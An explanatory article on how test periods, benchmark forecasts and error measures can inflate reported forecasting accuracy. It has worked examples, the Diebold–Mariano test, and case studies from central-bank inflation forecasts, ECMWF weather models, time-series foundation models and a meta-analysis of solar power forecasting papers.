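# Optimism in reported forecast accuracy: how test periods, benchmarks and error measures bias comparisons between forecasting models

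## How forecasts are tested and scored

A forecasting model is a rule that uses the recorded past of a series, such as hourly electricity prices or monthly inflation, to predict its future values. Researchers in economics, energy, finance and machine learning regularly publish new models, and most of their papers include a table in which the new model has a smaller error than its rivals. The reduction in error that a paper claims over earlier or rival models is its reported gain. Reported gains may partly reflect better forecasting, but they also depend on the test dates, the methods chosen for comparison and the formula used to measure error. Any of these choices can make the gain larger without improving the forecasts. Forecasters speak of optimism when the error reported in a paper is smaller than the error a user of the model would later see.

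### Fitting data, origin and horizon

Researchers can't score a forecast until the date it concerns has passed, so they test models on old data. They cut a recorded series at some date and set the model's parameters using only the earlier part, called the fitting data (or training data in machine learning). Then they forecast the later part, called the test period, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The forecast origin is the last date whose value the model may use, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date being forecast. A forecast of inflation in early 2023, made in early 2022, has a horizon of four quarters.

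Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon, often by a lot. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, scored the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2018. The average miss was 0.10 percentage points for the current quarter, 0.29 for the next quarter and 0.87 for four quarters ahead.

A model's errors on the data used to fit it usually understate its errors on new data. Fitting sets the parameters to make the errors on those data small, partly by matching random variation that will not recur. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten successive observations, so its error on them is zero, but its forecast of the eleventh may be far off. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, therefore warn against using errors on the fitting data to judge the size of future errors, and describe the usual remedy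 of holding back about a fifth of the sample as a test period.

The remedy works only while the held-back data stay out of every decision about the model. Researchers who also need to choose settings, such as the size of a neural network, set aside the end of the fitting data for that. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) did this in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, which forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They fitted their models on about 3,840 trading days from January 2006 to September 2021, used the last tenth of those days to choose settings, and tested the models on the following 966 days, up to July 2025.

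### One origin or many

In the simplest design, the researcher splits the data once and forecasts the whole test period from one origin. With one series, this yields only one forecast at each horizon, and the result can depend heavily on what happened in that window. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, give the example of a test window in the Christmas season, when errors may not be representative of the rest of the year. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, adds that an outlier or a lasting jump in the level of the series can make a poor model score better than a more suitable one.

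Rolling-origin evaluation reduces this dependence. The researcher forecasts from one origin, moves the origin forward by one or more steps, forecasts over the same horizon again, and continues to the end of the data. With 120 months of data and a twelve-month horizon, a single origin at month 108 gives one error for a forecast twelve months ahead, whereas origins at every month from 84 to 108 give twenty-five. An average over a single split also mixes easy forecasts for next month with hard ones for next year, because forecasts from a common origin have varying horizons, while forecasts from many origins can all share one horizon (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*).

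At each new origin, the researcher can refit the model on the whole record so far, refit it on a window of constant length that drops the oldest values, or keep the parameters fixed and only feed in the new values. Sitaula and Opitz took the last approach, fitting once and then issuing 966 one-day-ahead forecasts. Authors who refit their own model every month but leave a rival's parameters unchanged are partly comparing refitting schedules.

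With a rolling origin, each test value joins the fitting data for later origins, so a coding error can let a model use a value before forecasting it. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it has a similar effect, because the early values then contain information from later ones. Hewamalage and colleagues call both problems data leakage. Using more origins also does not lengthen the record. The twenty-five origins in the example together cover three years, all of which may have been calm.

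### Three measures of error

In this section, $y_t$ is the actual value on date $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is the error and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Most accuracy figures in this literature are mean absolute errors (MAE), root mean squared errors (RMSE) or mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE).

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

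MAE is the average size of the errors, in the units of the series. RMSE has the same units but gives large errors more weight because it squares them. It equals MAE when all the errors are the same size and is larger otherwise. MAPE expresses each error as a percentage of the actual value, which removes the units, so authors can report a figure for power demand alongside one for retail sales.

Suppose a garden shop records its sales in thousands of euros, and a model forecasts each quarter of one year from the quarter before.

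| Quarter | Actual | Forecast | Error | Squared error | Absolute error as % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 125 | 130 | −5 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 160 | 148 | 12 | 144 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 117 | 3 | 9 | 2.5 |

The absolute errors add up to 22, so the MAE is 5.5. The squared errors add up to 182, so the RMSE is 6.7. The percentage errors average 4.0%, which is the MAPE. The third quarter's large error accounts for 55% of the total absolute error and 79% of the total squared error.

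Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) can rank two forecasts in opposite orders. The constant forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean of the values, and the one with the smallest absolute error is their median. If a shop sells none of a spare part for four weeks and ten in the fifth, a forecast of zero every week has an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 4.5, while a forecast of two every week has an MAE of 3.2 and an RMSE of 4.0. MAE therefore favors the zero forecast, even though a shop that followed it would never stock the part. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) has other faults, which are worst when actual values are close to zero.

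### Naive forecasts and the error ratio

Whether a MAPE of 4% is good depends on how hard the series was to forecast on the test dates, so forecasters usually score a simpler or established method on the same dates for comparison. They call this a benchmark forecast. The most basic one is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. For series with a yearly or weekly pattern, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For example, *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, uses last January's figure as the forecast for next January.

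These forecasts look crude but can be very hard to improve on. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. The naive forecast is theoretically optimal for such a series, so a more complex model can beat it only by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that share prices, wind speed and wind power behave much like random walks. The seasonal naive forecast is likewise optimal when each value depends only on the one a full cycle earlier, plus noise.

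The error ratio puts the model and the yardstick into one number:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{benchmark forecast's error on the same dates}}$$

A value below 1 means the model is better. Suppose the garden shop sold 96, 120, 152 and 117 in the four quarters of the previous year.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Model's MAE divided by this MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
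| Model | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.0% | |
| Naive (last quarter) | 29.3 | 30.6 | 23.1% | 0.19 |
| Seasonal naive (same quarter last year) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.9% | 1.10 |

The model's error is less than a fifth of the naive forecast's, but 10% higher than that of a forecast that repeats last year's figures. Its MAPE is 4% in both comparisons, so reporting the MAPE alone, or beside only the naive forecast, would mislead readers about the model's accuracy.

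On real data, a model can have a low percentage error and still be no more accurate than a naive forecast. The best single-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network built for sequences) that Sitaula and Opitz tested on stock market data had an average mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 0.843%. The naive forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's close will equal today's, had a MAPE of 0.817% on the same 966 days, so the ratio of the LSTM's error to the naive forecast's was 1.03. None of their other models, from linear regression to three-layer networks, had a lower average error than the naive forecast.

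The ratio also helps when conditions become harder to forecast. In Coroneo's evaluation, the Bank of England's average error four quarters ahead rose from 0.87 percentage points in 2014–2018 to 2.39 in 2019–2023, a period that includes the inflation surge of 2022. The naive forecast's average error also rose, from 1.32 to 3.09, so the error ratio went from 0.66 to 0.77. The Bank lost some of its advantage, but most of the rise in its error came from the later period being harder to forecast.

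### The Diebold–Mariano test

An error ratio of 0.97 over a few dozen dates may reflect skill or luck. To tell them apart, researchers most often use a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It starts from the loss difference on each date, which with squared errors is

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

where $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the errors of the two forecasts. The difference is negative on dates when forecast 1 came closer and positive when forecast 2 did. If the two are equally accurate in the long run, the mean of these differences, $\bar{d}$, should lie near zero, and its standard error shows how far from zero chance alone could carry it. The test statistic is the mean divided by the standard error. In a large sample, a value beyond about ±2 leads researchers to reject equal accuracy at the 5% level.

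The standard error needs care when forecasts reach more than one step ahead. A forecast made in March for the following March shares nine months of future with one made in June for the following June. A shock in December spoils both. The errors therefore move together, and twenty such forecasts hold less information than twenty separate trials would. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of machine-learning and traditional models for Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses the standard correction:

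$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_k\right)/n}}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the loss differences, and $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ dates apart. When $h = 1$, the sum is empty and the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error.

In an invented example, twenty quarterly loss differences at a horizon of four quarters have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the standard error is 0.22 and the statistic is 2.24, enough to reject equal accuracy. If the covariances at one, two and three quarters apart are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the correction replaces the variance of 1 with 4, the variance plus twice the sum of the covariances. The standard error doubles to 0.45 and the statistic falls to 1.12, which is too small to reject equal accuracy. Harvey,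 Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample adjustment multiplies the statistic by 0.82, reducing it to 0.92.

Sitaula and Opitz ran the test on the averaged forecasts of ten LSTMs for the S&P 500. Over 966 days, the networks' squared error was on average 79.5 squared index points a day higher than the naive forecast's, with a standard error of about 59. The test statistic was 1.35 and the p-value 0.18. The networks did slightly worse, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Sitaula and Opitz warn that failing to reject the null hypothesis is also weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

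The result can also depend on the loss function. For 2019–2023, Coroneo found the Bank of England's forecasts significantly better than the naive forecast at every horizon when she used absolute errors, but other loss functions gave less consistent results. Because each half of her sample had only twenty quarters, she also required a test statistic beyond ±2.57 instead of the usual ±1.96. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) report in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that when loss differences stay strongly correlated over long periods, the test may reject equal accuracy too often or miss real differences, even with the usual correction. This problem can affect comparisons with naive benchmarks, and Coroneo and Iacone encountered it when comparing simple inflation forecasts with two such benchmarks.

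### Same dates or different dates

When researchers test several models in one paper on the same series, dates and horizon, a shock in the test period affects every model's errors. Differences between those errors then come from the models and from how carefully the researchers set up the competing ones. Error figures from two different papers can also differ because the series, dates or horizons differ.

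On the S&P 500, a miss of 0.8% is 20 points when the index is at 2,500 and 48 points when it is at 6,000. A model tested in the earlier years, when the index was lower, would therefore have less than half the RMSE of an equally skilled model tested later. The naive forecast's RMSE over Sitaula and Opitz's test period was 53 points, and they explain how other researchers can get 30 to 40 points with similar networks. One common step is to smooth the prices before scoring the forecasts against them, which they estimate lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points without improving the forecasts.

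The Diebold–Mariano test cannot compare models from papers whose test periods have no dates in common, because it needs both models' losses on every date. Error ratios are more comparable across papers than raw errors, provided that both papers use the same benchmark and horizon, but they still depend on the test period. The Bank of England's ratio, for example, rose from 0.66 to 0.77 between two five-year periods for the same series and horizon.

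## Three explanations for falling error figures

Later papers on a forecasting problem often report lower errors than earlier ones. Many forecasters attribute this to better methods, more data and faster computers. Critics of current testing practice attribute much of the reported gain to the datasets, competing models and settings that researchers choose when they evaluate their own models. Others, many of them econometricians, argue that accuracy depends on conditions, so an average over one period can't show which of two models is better. All three explanations can be partly right about the same pair of papers.

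### Splitting a fall in error into two parts

Rearranging the error ratio, with the naive forecast as the benchmark, gives an identity:

$$\text{model error} = \text{naive error} \times \text{error ratio}$$

The identity holds for MAE, RMSE or MAPE, provided both errors use the same measure. The naive error reflects how hard the test period was to forecast, and the ratio reflects how much the model improved on repeating old values. A model's error can fall because either the naive error or the ratio fell.

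In a hypothetical example, an early paper tests its model on electricity prices during an energy crisis, and a later paper tests a different model in a calm year.

| | Naive MAPE | Error ratio | Model MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early paper, shock period | 15 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Later paper, calm year | 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Change | −66.7% | +12.5% | −62.5% |

The later model's error was 62.5% lower than the early model's, but its advantage over the naive forecast was half as large, at 10% compared with 20%. If the later model's error had stayed at 0.90 times the naive forecast's through the crisis, its MAPE would have been 13.5, worse than the early model's 12.

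The percentage changes in the table do not add up, because the identity is a product. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{4.5}{12} = \ln\frac{5}{15} + \ln\frac{0.90}{0.80} \qquad\text{or}\qquad -0.98 = -1.10 + 0.12$$

The calmer period accounts for 112% of the fall, and the smaller advantage over the naive forecast offsets the extra 12%. The same calculation works when errors rise. For the Bank of England's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead, Coroneo's figures give 1.01 = 0.85 + 0.16 for the increase between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023. The 0.85 is the effect of harder conditions, which account for about 84% of the increase.

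The split depends on which naive forecast the researcher uses, as the garden shop's two very different ratios showed.

Models tested on the same dates in one paper have the same naive error, which cancels out when they are compared. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses a similar split, by subtraction instead of division, for forecasts used to choose among 19 language models. It separates each error into the average across all 19 models and a remainder specific to one model. With monthly data, the naive forecast had a lower MAE than the historical mean but led to worse choices. Much of the reduction in MAE was in the average error, which does not affect the models' ranking.

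### Better methods, data and computing

Weather forecasting is the best-documented case of real progress. According to Bauer et al. (2015), forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. They credit decades of scientific and technological work, including supercomputers and satellite observations. Forecasters compare these forecasts with the weather every day, which leaves little room for choosing a convenient test period.

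The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization that issues global forecasts, also publishes the evidence needed to apply the identity. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) scores six-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. The RMSE, averaged over twelve months, reached a record low in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere the naive forecast's error had also fallen, so easier conditions probably helped. In the northern hemisphere it had risen, so the error ratio must have fallen, and easier conditions can't explain the improvement. A different score, based on the correlation between forecast and actual patterns, showed no clear recent improvement, partly because variation within and between years masks it.

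ECMWF also compares its current model with forecasts from ERA5, a record of past weather that it produces with one fixed version of the model. If both do better in the same year, the weather was probably easier to predict. Three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone positions had a record-low average error of just under 150 km, but the error relative to ERA5 had stayed roughly constant for several years. Haiden and colleagues therefore attribute the record partly to a more predictable season and partly to improvements in the model. By the same reasoning, ECMWF attributed its lower scores in summer 2024 to natural variability, because other forecasting centers and AI models had a similar drop.

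Machine learning has recently added to these gains. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that ECMWF's machine-learning models typically have errors 5–15% lower than its physics-based models for forecasts several days ahead. The machine-learning models do better on most variables and on tropical cyclone tracks, but generally worse on cyclone intensity.

Outside weather, the strongest recent evidence of progress comes from time series foundation models, which researchers train once on many series and then apply to new series without refitting. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduces a Google model with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion data points. It ranks first among pre-trained models on three benchmark datasets, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. The model matched or beat its competitors without data on related series or known future events,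 such as planned promotions. It improved further when Jain and Sen added this information, which helps show where part of the gain came from.

Easier test data can't explain TimesFM-3's improvement over TimesFM 2.5, released about a year earlier, because *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares both on the same series and divides their errors by the seasonal naive forecast's. It reports results on the short-horizon part of GIFT-Eval for eight structural features of the series. TimesFM-3's ratios range from 0.51 to 0.70 and TimesFM 2.5's from 0.53 to 0.74, and TimesFM-3 has the lower ratio for all eight features, by 2–9%. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, includes a snapshot of GIFT-Eval results in which all three foundation models listed have a lower loss than every statistical or neural baseline.

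People who trust such rankings can also point to the history of shared tests. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) present this argument, then dispute it, in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. ImageNet, a collection of labeled images, and CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, drove progress in their fields by giving everyone the same target. The M competitions did something similar for forecasting, for instance by showing the value of training one model on many series. On this view, fair tests on representative data are enough for progress, even if nobody knows which component of a winning model helped.

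### Favorable evaluation

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game*, argue that researchers who work on long-term forecasting have come to treat lower benchmark errors as a goal in itself. They trace the habit to Informer, a neural network whose 2021 paper popularized a standard test with a few fixed datasets, horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and errors averaged over all forecasts. This made models easier to compare, but it also turned tables of results into unofficial rankings, which gave researchers a reason to design models that did slightly better on those datasets, whether or not the models would do better elsewhere.

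Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto illustrate their point with a table of three unnamed methods from 2025. On a dataset about electricity transformers, the methods' mean squared errors at the shortest horizon are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. The first method has the lowest squared error at all four horizons, but the second has the lowest absolute error at all four, so a paper could present either as the best. They ask what has actually improved when a model lowers the squared error by 0.003.

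They also object to averaging errors over the whole test period, because the average hides how much accuracy varies. For example, a simple linear model's forecasts of the oil temperature in an electrical transformer are close to the actual values in some stretches and far off in others. A model that smooths over a few outliers will also have a higher error than one that follows them, even if it represents the underlying trend better. They recommend reporting where and why a model fails, and judging forecasts by how close they are to the actual values, whether they preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they help with decisions.

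If researchers have adapted their models to a few datasets, the reported errors are too low, and users will see larger errors on their own data. Average error may also be a poor guide to usefulness, even if the reported figures are accurate. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto give reasons to expect both problems, but they do not test whether the accuracy gains disappear on new data.

Moretti and colleagues argue, more narrowly, that researchers often credit a new component for gains that come from other differences between the models, such as whether a model receives calendar information. Their experiments support this. They describe a resulting cycle in which researchers announce improvements that later work soon casts doubt on. They don't think better datasets and fairer tuning would be enough, because a fair ranking of whole models still wouldn't show what made the winner better. However, they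 call the field's progress "tangible in many applications". They disagree with the optimists mostly about why errors fell and how much new architectures contributed.

Measuring progress may also be getting harder as benchmarks age. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, reports that gains on the popular ones are slowing, so real improvements are harder to separate from noise and implementation details. Forecasting also lacks a reference point, comparable to human performance on language tasks, that would show how much room for improvement remains. Foundation models add the risk of contamination, meaning that their training data included the test data or closely related data. Contamination is especially hard to detect in time series, because a column of numbers contains few clues to its source.

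Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured how much an evaluator's choices can change a result. They work for Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and used 67 months of data to forecast the monthly value of completed work. The company's own method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum. In forecasts of the total for the whole market, it ranked second of 19 methods, and no method was significantly better, but in forecasts for the 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

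The two evaluations differed in other ways, including the number of methods and the starting dates. When Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and the same dates for both, the company's method still fell from second to 17th. They attribute this to differences in how much the series vary. In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's figure moves by 32%. Adding up customers' figures cancels most of their individual swings and leaves a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast.

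This result shows that evaluation choices can hide a real gain as well as exaggerate one. Two neural networks trained on all the customers together did best on individual customers, followed by two foundation models, but these newer methods showed no advantage on the market total. The study also supports the view that methods have improved, at least for irregular series like these.

### Accuracy that depends on conditions

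Asking which of two models is more accurate assumes that one answer holds for all dates. Suppose model A has an average error of 4 in calm months and 14 in shock months, while model B has errors of 5 and 9. If a share $s$ of the test months are shock months, their overall errors are

$$\text{MAE}_A = 4 + 10s \qquad \text{MAE}_B = 5 + 4s$$

Model A has the lower error when fewer than one month in six is a shock month, and model B has the lower error when there are more. In a two-year test with two shock months, A's error is 4.8 and B's is 5.3. With six shock months, A's error is 6.5 and B's is 6.0. Both tests are valid. A user choosing between the models needs each model's separate errors for shock months and other months, and an estimate of how often shocks will occur.

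Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommends measuring performance over successive stretches of dates instead of relying on one average. On this view, changes in a model's error ratio over time help show when the model works, and a single average hides them.

Besides shocks, forecasting conditions include the process that generates a series and the length of its history. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, compared TimesFM-3 with established statistical methods on 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes, with histories of 24 to 200 observations. They fixed their main design before making any forecasts. Since the series were new, TimesFM-3 could not have seen them in training, although it may have trained on similar ones.

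Neither TimesFM-3 nor the statistical methods were more accurate overall. On one type of seasonal series with at least four full cycles of history, an automatic version of ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts from past values and errors, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. With only two cycles, the automatic statistical methods often defaulted to non-seasonal models and forecast poorly. For forecasts up to twelve steps ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every setting, whereas each statistical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one setting.

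TimesFM-3 was not as reliable at longer horizons. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, it and two other foundation models forecast a decline in series that had leveled off. TimesFM-3 would look better in a paper that averaged over many short seasonal series, and ARIMA could look better in one that tested longer seasonal histories. The simulation covers only nine processes, so it can't show how common each condition is in practice.

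Critics of evaluation practice and people who stress changing conditions can read the same result differently. Moretti and colleagues, and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, cite Lorenzo Brigato and colleagues, who found that no single long-term forecasting model consistently beat the others across datasets and horizons. One reading is that the models are about equally good and small differences in tuning decide which one wins. Another is that each model suits certain kinds of series. To distinguish between these readings, researchers can check whether a model that wins on one kind of series wins again on new series of that kind. Rossi raises the same problem for economic predictors, where a relationship that seems to come and go may have been a fluke found by trying many predictors.

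### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different patterns in the two parts of the identity. If methods have improved, error ratios should fall from one paper to the next, even against a strong benchmark forecast. If evaluation choices explain the gains, model errors should fall mainly because researchers tested on easier dates, and error ratios mainly because they chose weaker benchmark forecasts. If conditions matter most, both the naive error and the ratio should vary with the period.

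| Evidence | Methods have improved | Evaluation choices explain the gain | Accuracy depends on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test length | The gain stays about the same in a longer test | The gain shrinks in a longer test | The gain grows or shrinks depending on the dates added |
| Shocks | The newer model leads in both calm and shock periods | Papers that leave shocks out report lower errors, and the lead shrinks when shocks go back in | The error ratio changes in shocks, and the ranking may reverse |
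| Error measures | The newer model leads on most measures | The lead appears mainly on the measure the authors emphasize | The best model can differ by measure, because RMSE gives shock dates more weight than MAE does |
| Benchmark forecasts | The lead remains after careful tuning of the benchmark forecast | The lead shrinks or disappears after careful tuning | Even a well-tuned benchmark forecast wins in some periods and loses in others |
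| Selection | Researchers who fix their datasets and dates in advance find similar gains | Gains are smaller when researchers fix these choices in advance | Gains recur on similar series and dates, but not on different ones |
| Unseen data | The gain persists | The gain shrinks, especially where contamination was likely | The gain persists where the new data resemble the old |

Some evidence fits more than one explanation. A low error from a single calm year may mean that the authors picked that year because it suited their model, or that they had no other data. Published tables rarely show which, but rerunning the model on other dates can show how much the choice of year mattered. Similarly, a lead may shrink on new data because the original result was luck or because the new period suits the model less. If the lead returns when similar conditions return, a difference in conditions becomes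 the more likely explanation.

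## Test length and season: what differs between papers

Solar photovoltaic (PV) power is a good field for measuring the effect of test length, because researchers have published hundreds of forecasting models and tested them over periods from one day to two years. In *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, Nguyen and Müsgens (2021) gathered errors from papers on these models and estimated how they vary with test length, publication year and model type.

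### Errors from 66 solar power papers

They found 180 papers published between 2007 and 2020. They dropped those that did not explain essentials such as the horizon, those that forecast only daily totals, and those whose errors they could not express as a percentage of the plant's output or capacity. From the remaining 66 papers they recorded 1,136 errors, each the average error of one model, and described each with 21 variables, such as the country, the horizon and the error measure. The median test period was 90 days and the longest was 730.

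Errors averaged 2.7% in one-day tests and about 10% across all longer tests. The gap appeared in every group of models and at every horizon. RMSE as a percentage of average output averaged 0.03% in one-day tests, 1/641 of the figure for longer tests. An error that small could as easily come from a mistake in a paper's units as from a good forecast.

To separate test length from other differences between papers, Nguyen and Müsgens fitted a linear regression:

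$$\text{error} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{test days} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{publication year} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{techniques} + \text{horizon} + \text{model type} + \varepsilon$$

"Techniques" is the number of data processing steps a model uses, and the last term is the part of the error that the variables don't explain. Each coefficient estimates how much the error differs, in percentage points, between results that are one unit apart on that variable and the same on the others.

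Across all 1,136 errors, each extra test day was associated with a 0.008-point higher error. At that rate, the error for similar models would be 2.9 points higher in a one-year test than in a one-day test. That is a large difference given the average error of 9.2%, but it is less than half of the raw gap of about 7 points. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, so it can't capture an effect concentrated in the very shortest tests.

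Nguyen and Müsgens's headline range of 0.007 to 0.026 points per day comes from separate regressions for newer models (machine learning and combinations of several methods) and classical statistical models, using only tests of a year or more. The coefficients therefore describe how errors change as a test grows from one year toward two, which adds no new season. The figure of 0.026, for classical models, implies that errors are 9.5 points higher in a two-year test than in a one-year test, but it is based on only 54 errors. Other differences between the few papers with two-year tests, such as their locations, are more likely to explain the increase than test length itself.

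### How much of the variation test length explains

In the regression on all tests, the variables together explained 15% of the variation in errors. When Nguyen and Müsgens kept only the 389 errors from tests of at least a year, the share rose to 35%. They describe this as the result of restricting the bias from test length. But both regressions include test length as a variable, so the rise comes from dropping the shorter tests. The published statistics show what changed:

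| | All tests | Tests of a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,136 | 389 |
| Variance of the errors (squared percentage points) | 95 | 52 |
| Variance explained by the regression | 15 | 18 |
| Share explained | 15% | 35% |

The explained variance grew by only a quarter. The share of variance explained rose mostly because total variance fell, since errors from long tests are less scattered. This still counts against short tests, whose errors vary widely for reasons that the recorded variables don't capture.

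The same statistics can be used to estimate roughly how much of the variance in published errors comes from test length. Test lengths have a standard deviation of 236 days, which at 0.008 points per day corresponds to 1.9 points of error. The errors have a standard deviation of 9.8 points. If test length is unrelated to the other variables, it accounts for about 4% of the variance. The true share is probably higher, since the straight line understates the effect of the shortest tests, but most of the variance has other sources. Nguyen and Müsgens did not record the season of each test, so the effect of season is part of the unexplained variance.

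These results can't correct the error reported in an individual paper. Suppose one paper reports an error of 10% over a full year and a later paper reports 8% over 30 days. At 0.008 points per day, testing on 335 fewer days lowers the expected error by 2.7 points, more than the 2-point improvement in the later paper. But reported errors typically differ from the regression's prediction by about 9 points, so the later model could still be much better or much worse than the earlier one.

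Leaving out short tests also changed the ranking of methods. For next-day forecasts, single machine-learning models averaged an RMSE of 17.5% of average output across all tests, fairly close to the 12% of the best combined models. In tests of a year or more, the single machine-learning models averaged 35%, compared with 19–20% for classical models and 15–17% for hybrid models, which combine methods. The lead of combined models over single ones also shrank, from as much as 72% to between 9% and 24%. But the long tests come from different papers, so this is not a retest of the same models on more dates.

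### What the yearly fall in errors includes

The average published error fell from 35% in 2007 to less than 8% in 2020, or about 2 points a year. In the regression, which holds test length fixed, the fall is 0.83 points a year across all tests and 0.79 points among tests of at least a year. The second figure is good evidence that methods have improved, because it excludes one-day and one-month tests. Nguyen and Müsgens report a headline range of 0.64 to 0.98 points a year, where the lower figure is for classical models and the higher is for newer ones. Only the higher figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

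The regression probably removes some real progress, because it also controls for the type of model and the number of processing techniques. If researchers lowered their errors by switching to hybrid models, that gain does not count toward the yearly fall in error.

Differences in the error measure could also make the yearly fall look larger than the true improvement. If a plant with a capacity of 100 kilowatts produces 20 on average, a forecast with an RMSE of 5 kilowatts has an error of 5% of capacity but 25% of average output. Nguyen and Müsgens recorded which measure each paper used but pooled them all in the regression. If later papers divided by capacity more often, the average error would fall without any improvement in forecasting. They also plotted the errors for each measure separately, and the trend was downward in every case, so a change of measure can't explain the whole fall.

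The main regression also leaves out country and forecast time step. A shift toward sunnier sites would lower errors, since clear skies are easier to forecast. Finally, the 1,136 errors come from 66 papers, about 17 per paper. Errors from one paper often share a site and a test period, so they carry less information than the same number of errors from separate studies would. An ordinary regression does not account for this, so its estimates are probably less certain than they appear.

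The paper went through several versions. A November 2021 preprint, *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, uses the same 1,136 errors but groups the models differently.

| Change in error, percentage points | Conference paper | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Per extra test day, all tests | +0.008 | +0.009 |
| Per extra test day, by model group, tests of a year or more | +0.007 to +0.026 | +0.003* to +0.022 |
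| Per publication year, all tests | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Per publication year, tests of a year or more | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Per publication year, classical models | −0.64* | +0.89* |
| Per publication year, newer models | −0.98 | −1.50 (single machine-learning models), −0.08* (combined models) |

\* Not statistically significant.

The overall figures barely changed, and the averages for one-day and longer tests stayed the same. The yearly fall for newer models came almost entirely from single machine-learning models. Hybrid models had the lowest errors, but the combined group they belong to shows no clear trend.

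*Applied Energy* published the final version, *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, in 2022. Its abstract again links longer tests to higher errors, reports some evidence of "cherry picking" and recommends tests of at least one year. But the journal version drew on 69 papers instead of 66. It also lists the clear sky index, which compares output with what a cloudless sky would allow, among the most effective processing techniques, whereas the preprint linked that index to errors 3.2 points higher. The coefficients in the table come from the 2021 versions and should not be cited as the journal's.

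### The trend against a benchmark forecast

Nguyen and Müsgens also looked for the trend in error ratios, which solar forecasters usually report as a skill score:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \text{error ratio}$$

A model with an error ratio of 0.80 has a skill score of 20%. In *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) collected 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers, all calculated from RMSE. An earlier version of the paper has 4,758. The papers used three benchmarks: persistence, which is the naive forecast; smart persistence, which adjusts the naive forecast for the expected change in sunlight under a clear sky; and a mix of smart persistence and a long-run average. The regressions controlled for the choice of benchmark, test length, climate zone, model type and other variables.

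| Change in skill score, percentage points | Up to 1 hour ahead | 1 to 6 hours ahead | More than 6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per publication year | +1.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Per extra 365 days of testing | −4.0 | −2.9 | +6.6 |

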